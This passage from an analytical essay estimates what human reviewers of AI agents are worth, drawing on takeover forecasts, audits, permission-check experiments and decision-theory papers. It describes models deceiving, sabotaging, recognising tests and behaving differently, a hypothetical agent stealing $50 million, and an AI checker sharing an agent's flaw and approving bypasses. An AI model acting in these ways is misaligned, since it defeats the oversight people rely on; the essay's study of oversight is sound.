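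A company can't compare "low" with a break-even probability of 1.2%. If "very low" meant one in 1,000 and "low" meant one in 50, the August change would make the payments employee worth paying for, but if they meant one in a million and one in 100,000, it would make no difference. The ratings also concern catastrophes rather than the theft of $50 million, and they cover harm that a model causes as a side effect as well as harm it intends. The Opus 4.6 report also discusses monitoring and the security of the model's weights, so its rating presumably describes the risk that remains with those protections in place. Using that rating as p and multiplying it by d and a would therefore count some of the same oversight twice.

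The reasoning behind the ratings may be more useful than the ratings themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists the main grounds for them: experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates, the difficulty of producing a subtly misaligned model, and alignment tests before deployment. The incidents weakened at least two of these, because the tests before deployment missed the problem and earlier models would have been a poor guide to Mythos 5. In the simulated exercise, the other seven models that Anthropic tested took severely harmful actions in 12% to 39% of runs, less than half the rate of Mythos 5.

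### Expert forecasts

Paul Christiano, who heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in an interview that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). He put it significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. EconoTimes reports that he puts the three-year risk near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps (*Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026). Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge, and people who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as an individual who wanted to stop the US military (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026).

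None of these figures is p. A takeover requires that an AI is misaligned and that people fail either to notice it or to stop it. The 10% therefore includes the failure of human oversight, so it is closer to p × (1 − d × a) than to p. Christiano's numbers imply at least a 10% chance that some powerful system will be dangerously misaligned within the year, and a higher chance if people would stop some of those systems.

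The forecast also concerns systems that don't exist yet. Christiano sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. The 10% seems to allow for some slowing down, so dividing it by a third, which gives about 30%, doesn't give the chance that a superintelligence would take over. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported that hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems in about a month had helped change Christiano's view. Those results are evidence of how capable AI is becoming, and they bear on L and a at least as much as on the aims of any particular model. A government deciding whether people should approve each step in developing a much more powerful AI can use the 10%, with the corrections above, but a company choosing a reviewer for its payments agent can't.

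### Newer audits find more in the same models

Observed misbehaviour rates are the most plentiful evidence, and EleutherAI, an AI research group, has gathered several. OpenAI's monitors, which read models' written reasoning in ordinary use, flagged deception in about 4.8% of cases for one 2025 model and 1.6% for a later one. Google DeepMind's audits found sabotage in 2–3% of simulated coding and research tasks, but in only a fraction of a percent of more natural scenarios. EleutherAI took 2.5% as its central estimate of the observed rate and assumed that current methods catch about half of all misbehaviour, which implies a true rate of 5%. The result depends heavily on this assumption, and the most pessimistic combination of inputs gives a rate of 67%.

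These are rates per task, so they can't be used as estimates of p. They are more useful for showing how much the tests miss. When Anthropic releases a model, it often rescores its older models with the latest version of its auditing tool. EleutherAI tracked individual models across successive system cards and found that their scores for misaligned behaviour tended to rise. The models had not changed, so the newer audits apparently found behaviour that the earlier ones had missed.

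The higher scores could also come from a stricter judge rather than new discoveries, because the AI model that judges the transcripts changed with each card. EleutherAI also had to read the scores off bar charts, with an error of 0.1 to 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The finding is still a good reason to treat a new model's first audit as a lower bound. EleutherAI suggests keeping old models and their working environments so that auditors can test them again with each new method. If the results levelled off over successive audits, that level would be a fair estimate of the true rate, but people would already have relied on the model by then.

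### How much a clean record should lower p

If a payments agent has behaved well in every case that people have reviewed, p should usually fall. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the size of the fall. Let e be the chance that one reviewed case would expose the misalignment if it existed. This combines the chance that a misaligned agent would misbehave in that case with the chance that the reviewer would notice. Assume that a sound agent never looks misaligned and that the cases are independent. After n clean cases,

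new p = p × (1 − e)ⁿ / [p × (1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − p)].

Suppose that p, the probability that the agent is misaligned, starts at 10%, and that e, the chance that a reviewed case exposes a misaligned agent, is 1%. A misaligned agent would get through 100 reviewed cases without exposure about 37% of the time, and a sound agent always would. After 100 clean cases, p is therefore 0.0366 / (0.0366 + 0.9), or about 3.9%. It falls below the payments company's break-even probability of 1.2% after 221 clean cases, or after about 2,200 if e is 0.1%.

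If the agent behaves well whenever someone reviews it, e is zero. A sound agent and a misaligned one would then both produce a clean record, so p stays at 10% however long the record grows.

A realistic prior should include both careless and careful misaligned agents, because nobody knows which kind they might have. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent is misaligned but careless, and a 5% chance that it is misaligned and careful. Each reviewed case has a 1% chance of exposing the careless agent, while review never exposes the careful one.

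| Clean cases | Careless (e = 1%) | Careless (e = 0.1%) | Half careless (e = 1%), half careful | Careful (e = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.9% | 9.1% | 7.1% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.5% | 7.6% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | under 0.001% | 3.9% | 5.3% | 10% |

With the mixed prior, p never falls below about 5.3%. Before any review, a misaligned agent is equally likely to be careless or careful. After 100 clean cases, a misaligned agent has a 73% chance of being careful, because a clean record is stronger evidence against careless agents, which reviewers catch more easily. A company that uses the record to lower p should therefore also lower its estimate of d.

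The reviewed cases also have to resemble the ones where a misaligned agent would misbehave. A thousand clean payments of $500 are good evidence of how the agent handles payments of $500, but if a misaligned agent would wait for a chance to take $50 million, e is almost zero for each small payment. The employee catching nothing in ten years is weak evidence too, because it is almost as likely with the agent in the payments example (96%) as with a sound one (100%).

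### When models recognise tests

Developers can create tempting situations on purpose, which should make e much higher than it is for routine work. This helps only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano said in a November 2026 lecture that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. If a misaligned model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, e drops from 1% to 0.1%. A hundred clean tests then lower p from 10% to 9.1% instead of 3.9%.

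Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, every run in which a model did severe harm involved a belief that the situation was in some way fake. For Mythos 5, 76% of the harmful runs treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest the model accepted that the computer systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. Since the exercise was in fact a simulation, Anthropic couldn't tell how the same models would behave if they believed that the harm was real. (Some of the messages from supposed humans sounded machine-written, which may have given the test away.)

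Test results, good or bad, therefore don't directly determine p. The more often models recognise that they are being tested, the closer p should stay to its pre-test estimate, which rests largely on judgement.

### Deciding when p is in dispute

Suppose one adviser tells the payments company that p is 0.1% and another says 10%. The company will run the agent in any case and only has to decide whether to employ the reviewer. At 0.1%, employing the reviewer loses the company $55,000 a year, and at 10% it gains the company $440,000.

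An expected-value calculation averages the two advisers' estimates, weighted by how much the company trusts each. With equal trust, p is about 5% and the role is worth $192,500. V rises linearly with p, so a one-off decision depends only on this average, however much the advisers disagree. The role pays for itself if the company gives the pessimist more than about 11% of the weight.

Some would object that the weights are as arbitrary as the probabilities. Economists have developed rules based on how badly a choice could turn out, which rely less on p or not at all.

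### Balancing the best case against the worst

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies a designer who doesn't know whether an AI is aligned and doesn't assign a probability to either possibility. The AI chooses which patients receive a treatment. Each patient counts as +1 if the treatment helps them, −1 if it harms them, and 0 if they are untreated. An aligned AI tries to maximize the total, and a misaligned AI tries to minimize it. The designer knows what share of each group of patients the treatment helps, but can't check the AI's reasoning about individuals.

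The designer can fix the share of each group that receives treatment, leaving the AI to pick the patients, and can limit what the AI's data can reveal about them. The designer then ranks the options by a weighted sum of their best-case and worst-case results, with more weight on the worst case if the designer is more cautious.

In the simplest example, the treatment helps four patients in nine. Suppose the AI sees all the data and treats four-ninths of the group. An aligned AI picks exactly the patients who benefit and scores +4/9 per patient, while a misaligned one picks only patients who are harmed and scores −4/9. Treating nobody scores zero. Fixing a lower treatment rate shrinks the gain and the loss equally, so with unrestricted data the best-case gain always equals the worst-case loss. Treating nobody is therefore the best option if the worst case gets more than half the weight.

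Limiting the data makes the best-case gain larger relative to the worst-case loss. Suppose the designer chooses data that can show that a patient will certainly benefit but can never put the chance of benefit below one in three, and lets the AI treat a sixth of the group. An aligned AI can still find patients who will all benefit, scoring +1/6. A misaligned AI can do no worse than choose patients of whom a third benefit and two-thirds are harmed, scoring −1/18. The best-case gain is now three times the worst-case loss. With five-eighths of the weight on the worst case, this option scores +1/36, compared with −1/9 for the AI with full data.

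The limit works because an aligned AI needs to know who will benefit, while a misaligned AI needs to know who will be harmed. The designer therefore provides the first kind of information and restricts the second. If the treatment helps most of the group and the default is to treat everyone, the advice reverses, and the AI should be free to identify clear harm but not clear benefit. A payments company might apply the same idea by not telling its agent which transfers the bank can't reverse, since the agent doesn't need that information to pay suppliers but would find it very useful for stealing money.

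Fudenberg and Liang also find that the groups to hand over to the AI first are those in which the treatment's success rate is closest to 50%, because the designer is least sure what to do for them. Their example has three age groups, with success rates of 4/9 for patients aged 18–39, 7/10 for those aged 40–75 and 1/10 for the oldest. As designers become more cautious and put more weight on the worst case, they stop relying on the AI for the oldest group first (at a weight of about 0.56), then for the middle group (about 0.71) and finally for the youngest (about 0.90).

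This is because the designer can't set the minimum chance of benefit above the group's average. In the youngest group, an AI can still make useful choices from data with a high minimum. In the oldest group, the minimum can't exceed one in ten, so a misaligned AI can always pick patients of whom at least nine in ten are harmed.

This does not contradict Lonkar's rule, which sends doubtful documents to a person, because the two rules concern different kinds of doubt. Lonkar's applies when the machine's confidence is low after it has processed the document, while Fudenberg and Liang's applies when people are unsure before the AI has processed anything. The ordering also assumes that every patient matters equally, and it shifts when harm counts for more than benefit. For example, if harm is nine times as bad as benefit is good, treatment is worthwhile only above a 90% success rate, and the designer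 measures closeness from that rate.

The weight on the worst case isn't a probability of misalignment, and treating it as one would lead the model to recommend far fewer restrictions. In the example with three age groups, a designer who gave the worst case less than about 28% of the weight would not restrict the data in any of them. If p is 2%, a designer who used p as the weight would therefore let the AI see all the data. Restrictions are justified only if the losses are much larger than the gains, or if the designer believes the worst case deserves more weight than its probability. The model also leaves out partly aligned systems and learning over time.

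### Trusting advice only up to a point

In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) model a person who receives advice from an AI that may be misaligned. The person knows the probability that the AI reports honestly, but not what it will say if it is misaligned. They therefore look for the rule that gives the best average outcome they can guarantee, assuming that a misaligned AI will choose the most damaging reports.

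The best rule always involves what Dworczak and Smolin call a trust region, a set of reports that the person takes at face value. If a report falls outside the region, the person acts as if the AI had given the closest acceptable report on the region's edge. (Closeness here depends on how much the person would lose by acting on one belief when another is correct.)

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, an honest AI's estimates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the harm from an error grows with its square. Solving the equations for this case gives a trust region from about 11% to 89% if the chance of misalignment is 2%. When the AI says it is 99% sure, the person should therefore act as if it had said 89%. If the chance of misalignment is 10%, the region shrinks to between 24% and 76%. Limiting extreme reports in this way loses only a little accuracy, because honest ones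 are fairly rare, and it removes a misaligned AI's incentive to send them constantly.

If the question has only two possible answers, the AI's advice is worthless under this rule unless the AI is more likely than not to be aligned. At 50%, a misaligned AI can cancel out the honest reports by always giving the opposite answer. This is harder when there are more possible answers. Suppose that one of ten accounts is fraudulent and an honest AI would know which. The AI has a 30% chance of being aligned, and if misaligned it always names an innocent account. The account it names then has a 30% chance of being the fraudulent one, compared with 10% for an account picked at random. The probability of alignment above which the advice is useful is never higher than one half, and with N possible answers it can be as low as 1/N, provided that any information would improve the person's decision.

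When the person has only two possible actions and no information of their own, they should normally either follow the AI every time or ignore it completely. Suppose honest advice would divide a bank's loan applicants into two equal groups, one that earns the bank $6,000 per loan and one that loses it $2,000 per loan. Without advice, the bank lends to everyone and makes an average of $2,000 per applicant. If it follows an aligned AI, it lends only to the good group and averages $3,000 per applicant. If it follows a misaligned AI, it lends only to the bad group and averages −$1,000. The bank should therefore follow the AI if the AI is more than 75% likely to be aligned.

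A 2% or even 10% chance of misalignment is well below the 25% that would make this bank ignore the AI. But the model assumes that a misaligned AI tries to harm the person with every report. An agent that wants money might give excellent advice for years and lie once. For an agent like that, the thresholds are too low in ordinary decisions, and a probability below them gives little reassurance about the single large decision in which it lies.

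### Delegating everything and delegating one task

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) use expected value to ask how much alignment is enough. They argue that delegating to an AI should depend on how closely its values match the person's, how accurate its beliefs are, and its reach, meaning the options available to it. People routinely hire financial advisers who charge more than they would like, because the advisers' skill is worth more to them than what they lose through the conflict of interest.

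The first case is a person willing to delegate every possible decision, which requires near-perfect alignment. Suppose that, even after learning exactly what the AI believes and wants, the person would still prefer one act to another and the AI would not. Delegating a decision between just those two acts would then go wrong, so someone willing to delegate every decision can have no such disagreement with the AI. The proof assumes that a wide enough range of acts is available and that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and values. Even when the AI shares the person's values completely, the person must trust its estimates on every subject.

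Delegating a particular kind of task is much less demanding, because the AI only has to do better on average over the decisions that are likely to come up. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal probability. The average is −$12.50, so she leaves it closed and gets nothing. Bob can look into another box first, which rules out one of the four amounts. He doesn't value money as Alice does, since extra dollars matter less to him as the sums get larger. Even so, if he decides for her, she gains about $23 on average. (The paper's scoring method still favours Bob after he charges a $50 fee, but in money the fee would cost Alice more than he earns her.)

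Better information doesn't always make up for different values. In another example, the box contains −$5, $3 or $8. If Alice opens it every time, she makes $2 on average. Bob again looks into another box, but half the time he values every outcome at $4 more than Alice does, and the other half at $3 less. If he decides, she makes about $1.92 on average, so she should decide for herself. The paper reports a wider gap because its total for Bob leaves out two of his correct choices.

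An agent's reach can help or hurt the person who delegates to it. Alice might gain by delegating to someone with access to better boxes, even if they keep part of the winnings. She could even gain by delegating to someone who wants to harm her, if their worst option for her is better than the best one she has herself. With an AI agent, however, more reach usually increases the danger. Access to the company's accounts makes the agent more useful but also raises L, the amount it can steal.

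For the payments company, p therefore varies with what the agent is allowed to do. If the agent can only propose payments to suppliers the company has already approved, many kinds of hidden misalignment can't lead to a large theft, so p for that theft is lower than for an agent that can add new accounts. Herrmann and colleagues note that people could also learn by trial and error whether to delegate a given task, but that this becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.

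### Worst cases and averages

The main argument for worst-case rules is that they don't require guessing how a misaligned AI would behave. Dworczak and Smolin's rule guarantees a certain average payoff whatever a misaligned adviser says, so it holds even if people have misjudged the AI's aims. They also prove that, when the possible reports and the person's private information are finite, there is an optimal rule that is also the best response to one particular strategy of a misaligned adviser. Following that rule is therefore consistent with maximising expected value under a pessimistic view of what misaligned systems do.

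The objection to a rule that considers only the worst case is that it ignores how unlikely that case is. In Fudenberg and Liang's model, a designer who puts all the weight on the worst case never gives the AI any discretion, however much good an aligned AI would do. Evidence can't change this, because a hundred clean cases might lower the probability of misalignment from 10% to 3.9% but would leave the worst case the same. People who favour expected value can also point out that doing without the AI does harm, for example when patients miss a treatment that would have helped them.

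The result also depends on what the worst case includes. If the payments company will run the agent regardless, the worst outcome with the employee is that the employee misses the theft and the company loses $50 million plus the $60,000 cost of the role. Without the employee, it loses only the $50 million, so a company using strict worst-case reasoning would cut the role. If the company assumes the worst only about the agent's aims, and estimates that the employee has a 20% chance of noticing the theft and would then save half the money, the role is worth $4.94 million net of its cost.

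Dworczak and Smolin's compromise seems the most useful for human decision roles. It assigns a probability to the AI being misaligned and uses pessimistic assumptions about how a misaligned AI would behave. In the payments formula, that means using the best available estimate of p and setting d as if the agent were trying to get past the employee.

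## The chance that humans notice

In the payments example, the employee has a 20% chance of noticing the theft. In studies of people supervising AI agents, detection rates have ranged from about 5% to about 65%, depending on what people had to notice and how they worked. None of these studies used an agent with a hidden aim of its own, so none measures d directly.

A reviewer might notice a dangerous act, an error or a concealed aim. Most programmers can see that a command to delete a customer database is dangerous, whatever the agent's reason for issuing it. Only someone who knows the right answer can spot an error, such as a bill that ignores refunds. A concealed aim may not show in any single act. For example, a $40,000 payment to a new supplier may look routine even if it is part of a theft.

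The employee only needs to see that a transfer is dangerous or mistaken, not work out the agent's goal. Studies of dangerous acts and errors are therefore a reasonable guide to d if misaligned acts look dangerous or wrong, but they overstate d if those acts look normal.

### Sensitivity and readiness to object

In the terms of signal detection theory, blocking a bad act is a hit, so the detection probability d is the reviewer's hit rate.

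The hit rate depends on two separate things. Sensitivity is how different bad and sound acts look to the reviewer. Readiness to object is how little evidence the reviewer needs before blocking something. In the standard model, where the evidence follows a bell curve for each kind of act,

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has that percentage of the curve below it.

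Suppose one employee freezes 10% of sound payments and catches 50% of bad ones, while a colleague freezes 33% of sound payments and catches 80% of bad ones. Both have a sensitivity of about 1.28, so the colleague has the higher d only because they object more readily. Someone who caught 80% of bad payments while freezing only 10% of sound ones would have a sensitivity of about 2.12 and would be better at telling them apart. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models that check other models' work, warns that a single accuracy score can't distinguish a checker who sees more from one who has become more suspicious.

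Low sensitivity and reluctance to object have different remedies. Gaube and colleagues note that monitoring gets worse when the relevant cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across several systems. Putting a supplier's history next to each payment would therefore raise the employee's sensitivity. They also note that people interpret what they see partly according to the harm they think a mistake or an intervention would do. An employee whose manager complains about every late payment will object less often, even if suspicious payments look just as suspicious as before.

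Experience with a good agent also makes people less ready to object. In the advice-taking model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), people do better if they lean towards accepting advice from an AI that is more accurate than they are. An employee who learns to trust the agent is right to do so for ordinary payments, but is then less likely to catch a rare theft.

### Why most alarms are false

Let q be the share of acts that are bad, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

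q × h / [q × h + (1 − q) × f].

If bad acts are rare, q × h is tiny, and even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones.

Anthropic has published error rates for a system of this kind. In manual mode, its coding agent, Claude Code, shows the user a permission prompt before it runs a command or changes a file. In "auto mode", which Anthropic made the default for new sessions on many of its subscription plans in August 2026, an automated check, itself a Claude model, decides instead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast filter first flags anything suspicious, and the model then reasons about the flagged actions more carefully. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of sound actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The full check blocked only 0.4% of sound actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. (The miss rates come from only 52 dangerous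 actions, so they are rough.)

Applying these rates to a million actions gives the following results.

| Share of actions that are dangerous | Alarms from the fast filter | Share of those that are real | Alarms from the full check | Share of those that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 93,000 | 10% | 12,300 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 86,000 | 1.1% | 4,800 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 85,000 | 0.11% | 4,100 | 2.0% |
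| 1 in 1,000,000 | 85,000 | 0.001% | 4,000 | 0.02% |

If 100 of a million actions are dangerous, the fast filter catches about 93 of them and the full check catches 83. The fast filter also raises about 81,000 more false alarms.

Alarms can be worthwhile even when almost all of them are false. Suppose the payments agent makes 100,000 payments a year and the employee wrongly freezes 1% of the sound ones, or about 1,000. If the employee catches a real theft once in 250 years, there are about 250,000 false alarms for every catch. A catch saves $25 million on average, or about $100 per alarm. Leaving aside the other costs of the role, the alarms are worthwhile as long as checking and releasing a sound payment costs less than $100.

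Few people would keep raising alarms under those conditions, because they would almost certainly find nothing in their whole career. They also wouldn't need to raise alarms to have a good accuracy record, since an employee who approved every payment would be right more than 99.99% of the time despite having a d of zero.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

The largest direct comparison of people with an automated check comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never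 ran.

The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed flat.

If these rates applied to the payments employee, the role would be worth $25,000 a year at the early rate and −$35,000 at the late one.

The decline could reflect lower sensitivity or less readiness to object. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, but ordinary users reject about 3% of permission prompts. Suppose the testers wrongly rejected 3% of sound commands early on. If that rate had fallen to 0.5% by the time they were catching only 5% of dangerous commands, their sensitivity would have been unchanged and they would only have become less ready to reject commands of either kind. If it had stayed at 3%, they would barely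 have been distinguishing dangerous commands from sound ones. Some of the decline may also have occurred because people who click through quickly see more prompts and so are more likely to reach 50.

The 13.6% isn't a general human detection rate. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted someone's files, so they were probably less careful than an owner would be. But the commands were plainly dangerous, and a misaligned act that looked routine would be harder to spot. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was evaluating its own product, which it credits with about 25% more finished code changes among business users. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

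Ordinary users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. The gap doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully, because a plan is more likely than a single command to need changes, but it does show that they haven't simply stopped saying no.

The check's 89% also depends on the danger being obvious. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the April version on 253 actions for which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. It missed 81% of the dangerous ones. More than a third of the actions were edits to project files, which the check doesn't examine. Among the 160 actions it examined, it blocked about 30% of the dangerous ones and 32% of the sound ones, so its sensitivity, meaning its ability to tell the two apart, was roughly zero. Ji and colleagues attribute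 the difference from Anthropic's own figures to the harder workload. Anthropic later strengthened the check with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, and its miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

### The comparison from real use

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

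The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it can't show which mode is safer overall. Suppose each mode had a million sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. Serious unrequested harm would then have occurred in 63 flagged manual sessions and 72 flagged auto-mode sessions, even though the percentage is lower for auto mode. The true flagging rates might just as easily make auto mode look better.

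Users also chose their own mode. People who approve actions manually might do so because they are working on something risky, so their sessions would contain more harm however well they reviewed the actions. The experiment avoids this problem because the testers and the check reviewed the same commands. It is much better evidence about whether people notice harm, although the real sessions are better evidence that serious harm gets past people in practice.

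### What a person adds to an automated check

A company that already has an automated check needs to know how many more dangerous acts it would catch by adding a person. Anthropic reports that people blocked six commands that an automated check allowed, and the check blocked 800 that people approved.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
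| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check alone caught 937 commands, and the check and the person together would have caught 943. Adding the person raises detection from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People could have helped by catching the 116 commands that the check missed, but they caught only six of them. At their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16. Those commands seem to have been hard for people for the same reasons they were hard for the check.

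When a person works alongside a check, the formula for V should use only the increase in d that the person adds. In the payments example, each percentage point of detection is worth $5,000 a year (0.02 × 0.01 × 0.5 × $50 million). A person who adds 0.6 points prevents about $3,000 of expected harm and costs $60,000.

Users may have an advantage over the check because they know what they meant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. In one case, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) but had not mentioned overwriting the project's history. Users might catch many of these cases if they were paying attention. This experiment gave them little chance to use what they knew, because the testers' commands were dangerous whatever the user had meant.

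### When the checker shares the flaw

The 0.6-point figure holds only if the check works as well on a misaligned agent as it did in the experiment. An AI checker may have the same flaw as the agent it checks, especially if both come from the same developer or model. If training has taught both that bypassing a security control is acceptable when it gets the task done, the checker will approve the bypass. A person who doesn't share that view still has some chance of objecting.

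Suppose that, when the agent is misaligned, there is a probability s that the check has the same flaw and blocks none of the agent's misaligned acts. Otherwise it performs as it did in the experiment. If a person catches 13.6% either way, adding the person raises detection by

(1 − s) × 0.6 + s × 13.6 percentage points.

| Chance that the check shares the flaw (s) | Detection added by the person | Worth per year in the payments example |
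|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6 points | $3,000 |
| 10% | 1.9 points | $9,000 |
| 50% | 7.1 points | $35,000 |
| 90% | 12.3 points | $61,000 |
| 100% | 13.6 points | $68,000 |

The payments employee is about 24 times as valuable when a shared flaw is certain (s = 100%) as when there is none (s = 0%). Even so, the employee would be worth the $60,000 cost only if s were above about 88%. If the same protection cost $10,000, it would be worth buying if s were at least about 11%.

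Nobody has measured s. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: overeagerness, an honest mistake, instructions planted by an attacker, and a misaligned model. It tuned the check to the first two because it had examples of those, but says that the check should block a dangerous act whatever the reason. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's own explanations, which gives it some independence from the agent. However, both are Claude models, and the check's performance on 52 overeager actions is weak evidence of how it would judge an agent whose aims it shared.

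An independent checker doesn't have to be human. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent AI systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. They concluded that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have caught many of the errors. However, an AI model annotated the runs, and the errors were ordinary ones. A company worried about a shared flaw could therefore add a checker from another developer, which might be cheaper than a person. A person is most valuable if models from different developers are likely to share the flaw too, perhaps because they learned from similar data.

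People's judgments can also stop being independent of the check. If the employee treats the check's approval of a payment as a reason to approve it too, they will miss what the check misses. The employee should therefore judge the payment before seeing the check's result.

### Checking an agent's work for errors

People do better when their whole job is to decide whether a piece of work is right, but they still miss a lot. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology company supervised a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

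A second study, also with twelve people, compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People recognised 9 of 23 wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 12 of 23 with a cited summary, and 15 of 23 with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They accepted nearly all the right answers with each summary, so the list seems to have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, not just made them more suspicious. However, each summary was used for different tasks, and the list's tasks may have been easier. Several people accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable.

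The third study built the list into a new interface and tested it on twelve new people. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, too small a change to mean much with so few people. The published figures imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the improvement came entirely from rejecting two fewer right answers. Those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The new interface therefore looks worse for catching hidden misalignment, because d stayed the same and people had less reason to look again.

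*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined the steps between looking at an agent's work and catching a defect. The 36 participants used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the code had a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal, and the instructions warned that passing the tests didn't guarantee correctness. One program was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges but ignored refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero.

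Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). They did some extra checking in 65 cases, but it addressed a relevant risk in only 40. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, and in 30 of those they recognised what it meant. Most of the failures therefore came from checking the wrong thing. Whether an employee "reviewed" a payment would be a poor predictor of whether they would catch a problem.

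Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed (79%), they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Time was a better guide, as they spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across defects, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

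The payments employee's work is probably more like clicking through prompts than like the tasks in these studies, which gave people minutes to spend on each item. Developers treat approving prompts differently from reviewing code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or practices did this more often than those who didn't. That may be because heavy users both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

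Records of real work show that people catch many problems, but not what share they catch. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions with coding agents and counted a failure when the developer visibly objected. Where the record showed how a failure ended, the user had to correct the agent explicitly in about 91% of cases. The count leaves out failures that nobody noticed, so it can't be used to estimate d.

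### Watching for rare events

Psychologists knew long before AI agents existed that people are bad at watching for rare events. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) cites experiments that Mackworth published in 1950 and concludes that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention to a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. She therefore thought that an automatic alarm should monitor the display. But someone then has to notice when the alarm fails, and people don't monitor a system closely if it has worked well for a long time. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

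Bainbridge was writing about industrial control rooms, where operators may have nothing to do for hours. The half-hour limit may not apply to an employee who approves payments, because they have to respond to each one. But Anthropic's testers also had to respond to every prompt, and they still caught less as the session went on.

A recent failure may restore attention for a while. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. But those 11 cases came from six people, and overall the participants caught about 40% of hidden defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure. If the effect is real, the payments company's employee may no longer be attentive when a problem arrives, because thousands of sound payments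 might separate it from the last one.

In 2026, a human reviewer refused a harmful code change proposed by an AI agent, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*. This one success shows that d isn't zero for acts of that kind, but we would need to know how many similar acts got through to tell whether d is 5% or 50%.

### Losing the skill to review

A reviewer's sensitivity also depends on how well they know the work. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. If an advanced programmer stopped writing code and declined to the intermediate level, d for defects like these would fall by about a third.

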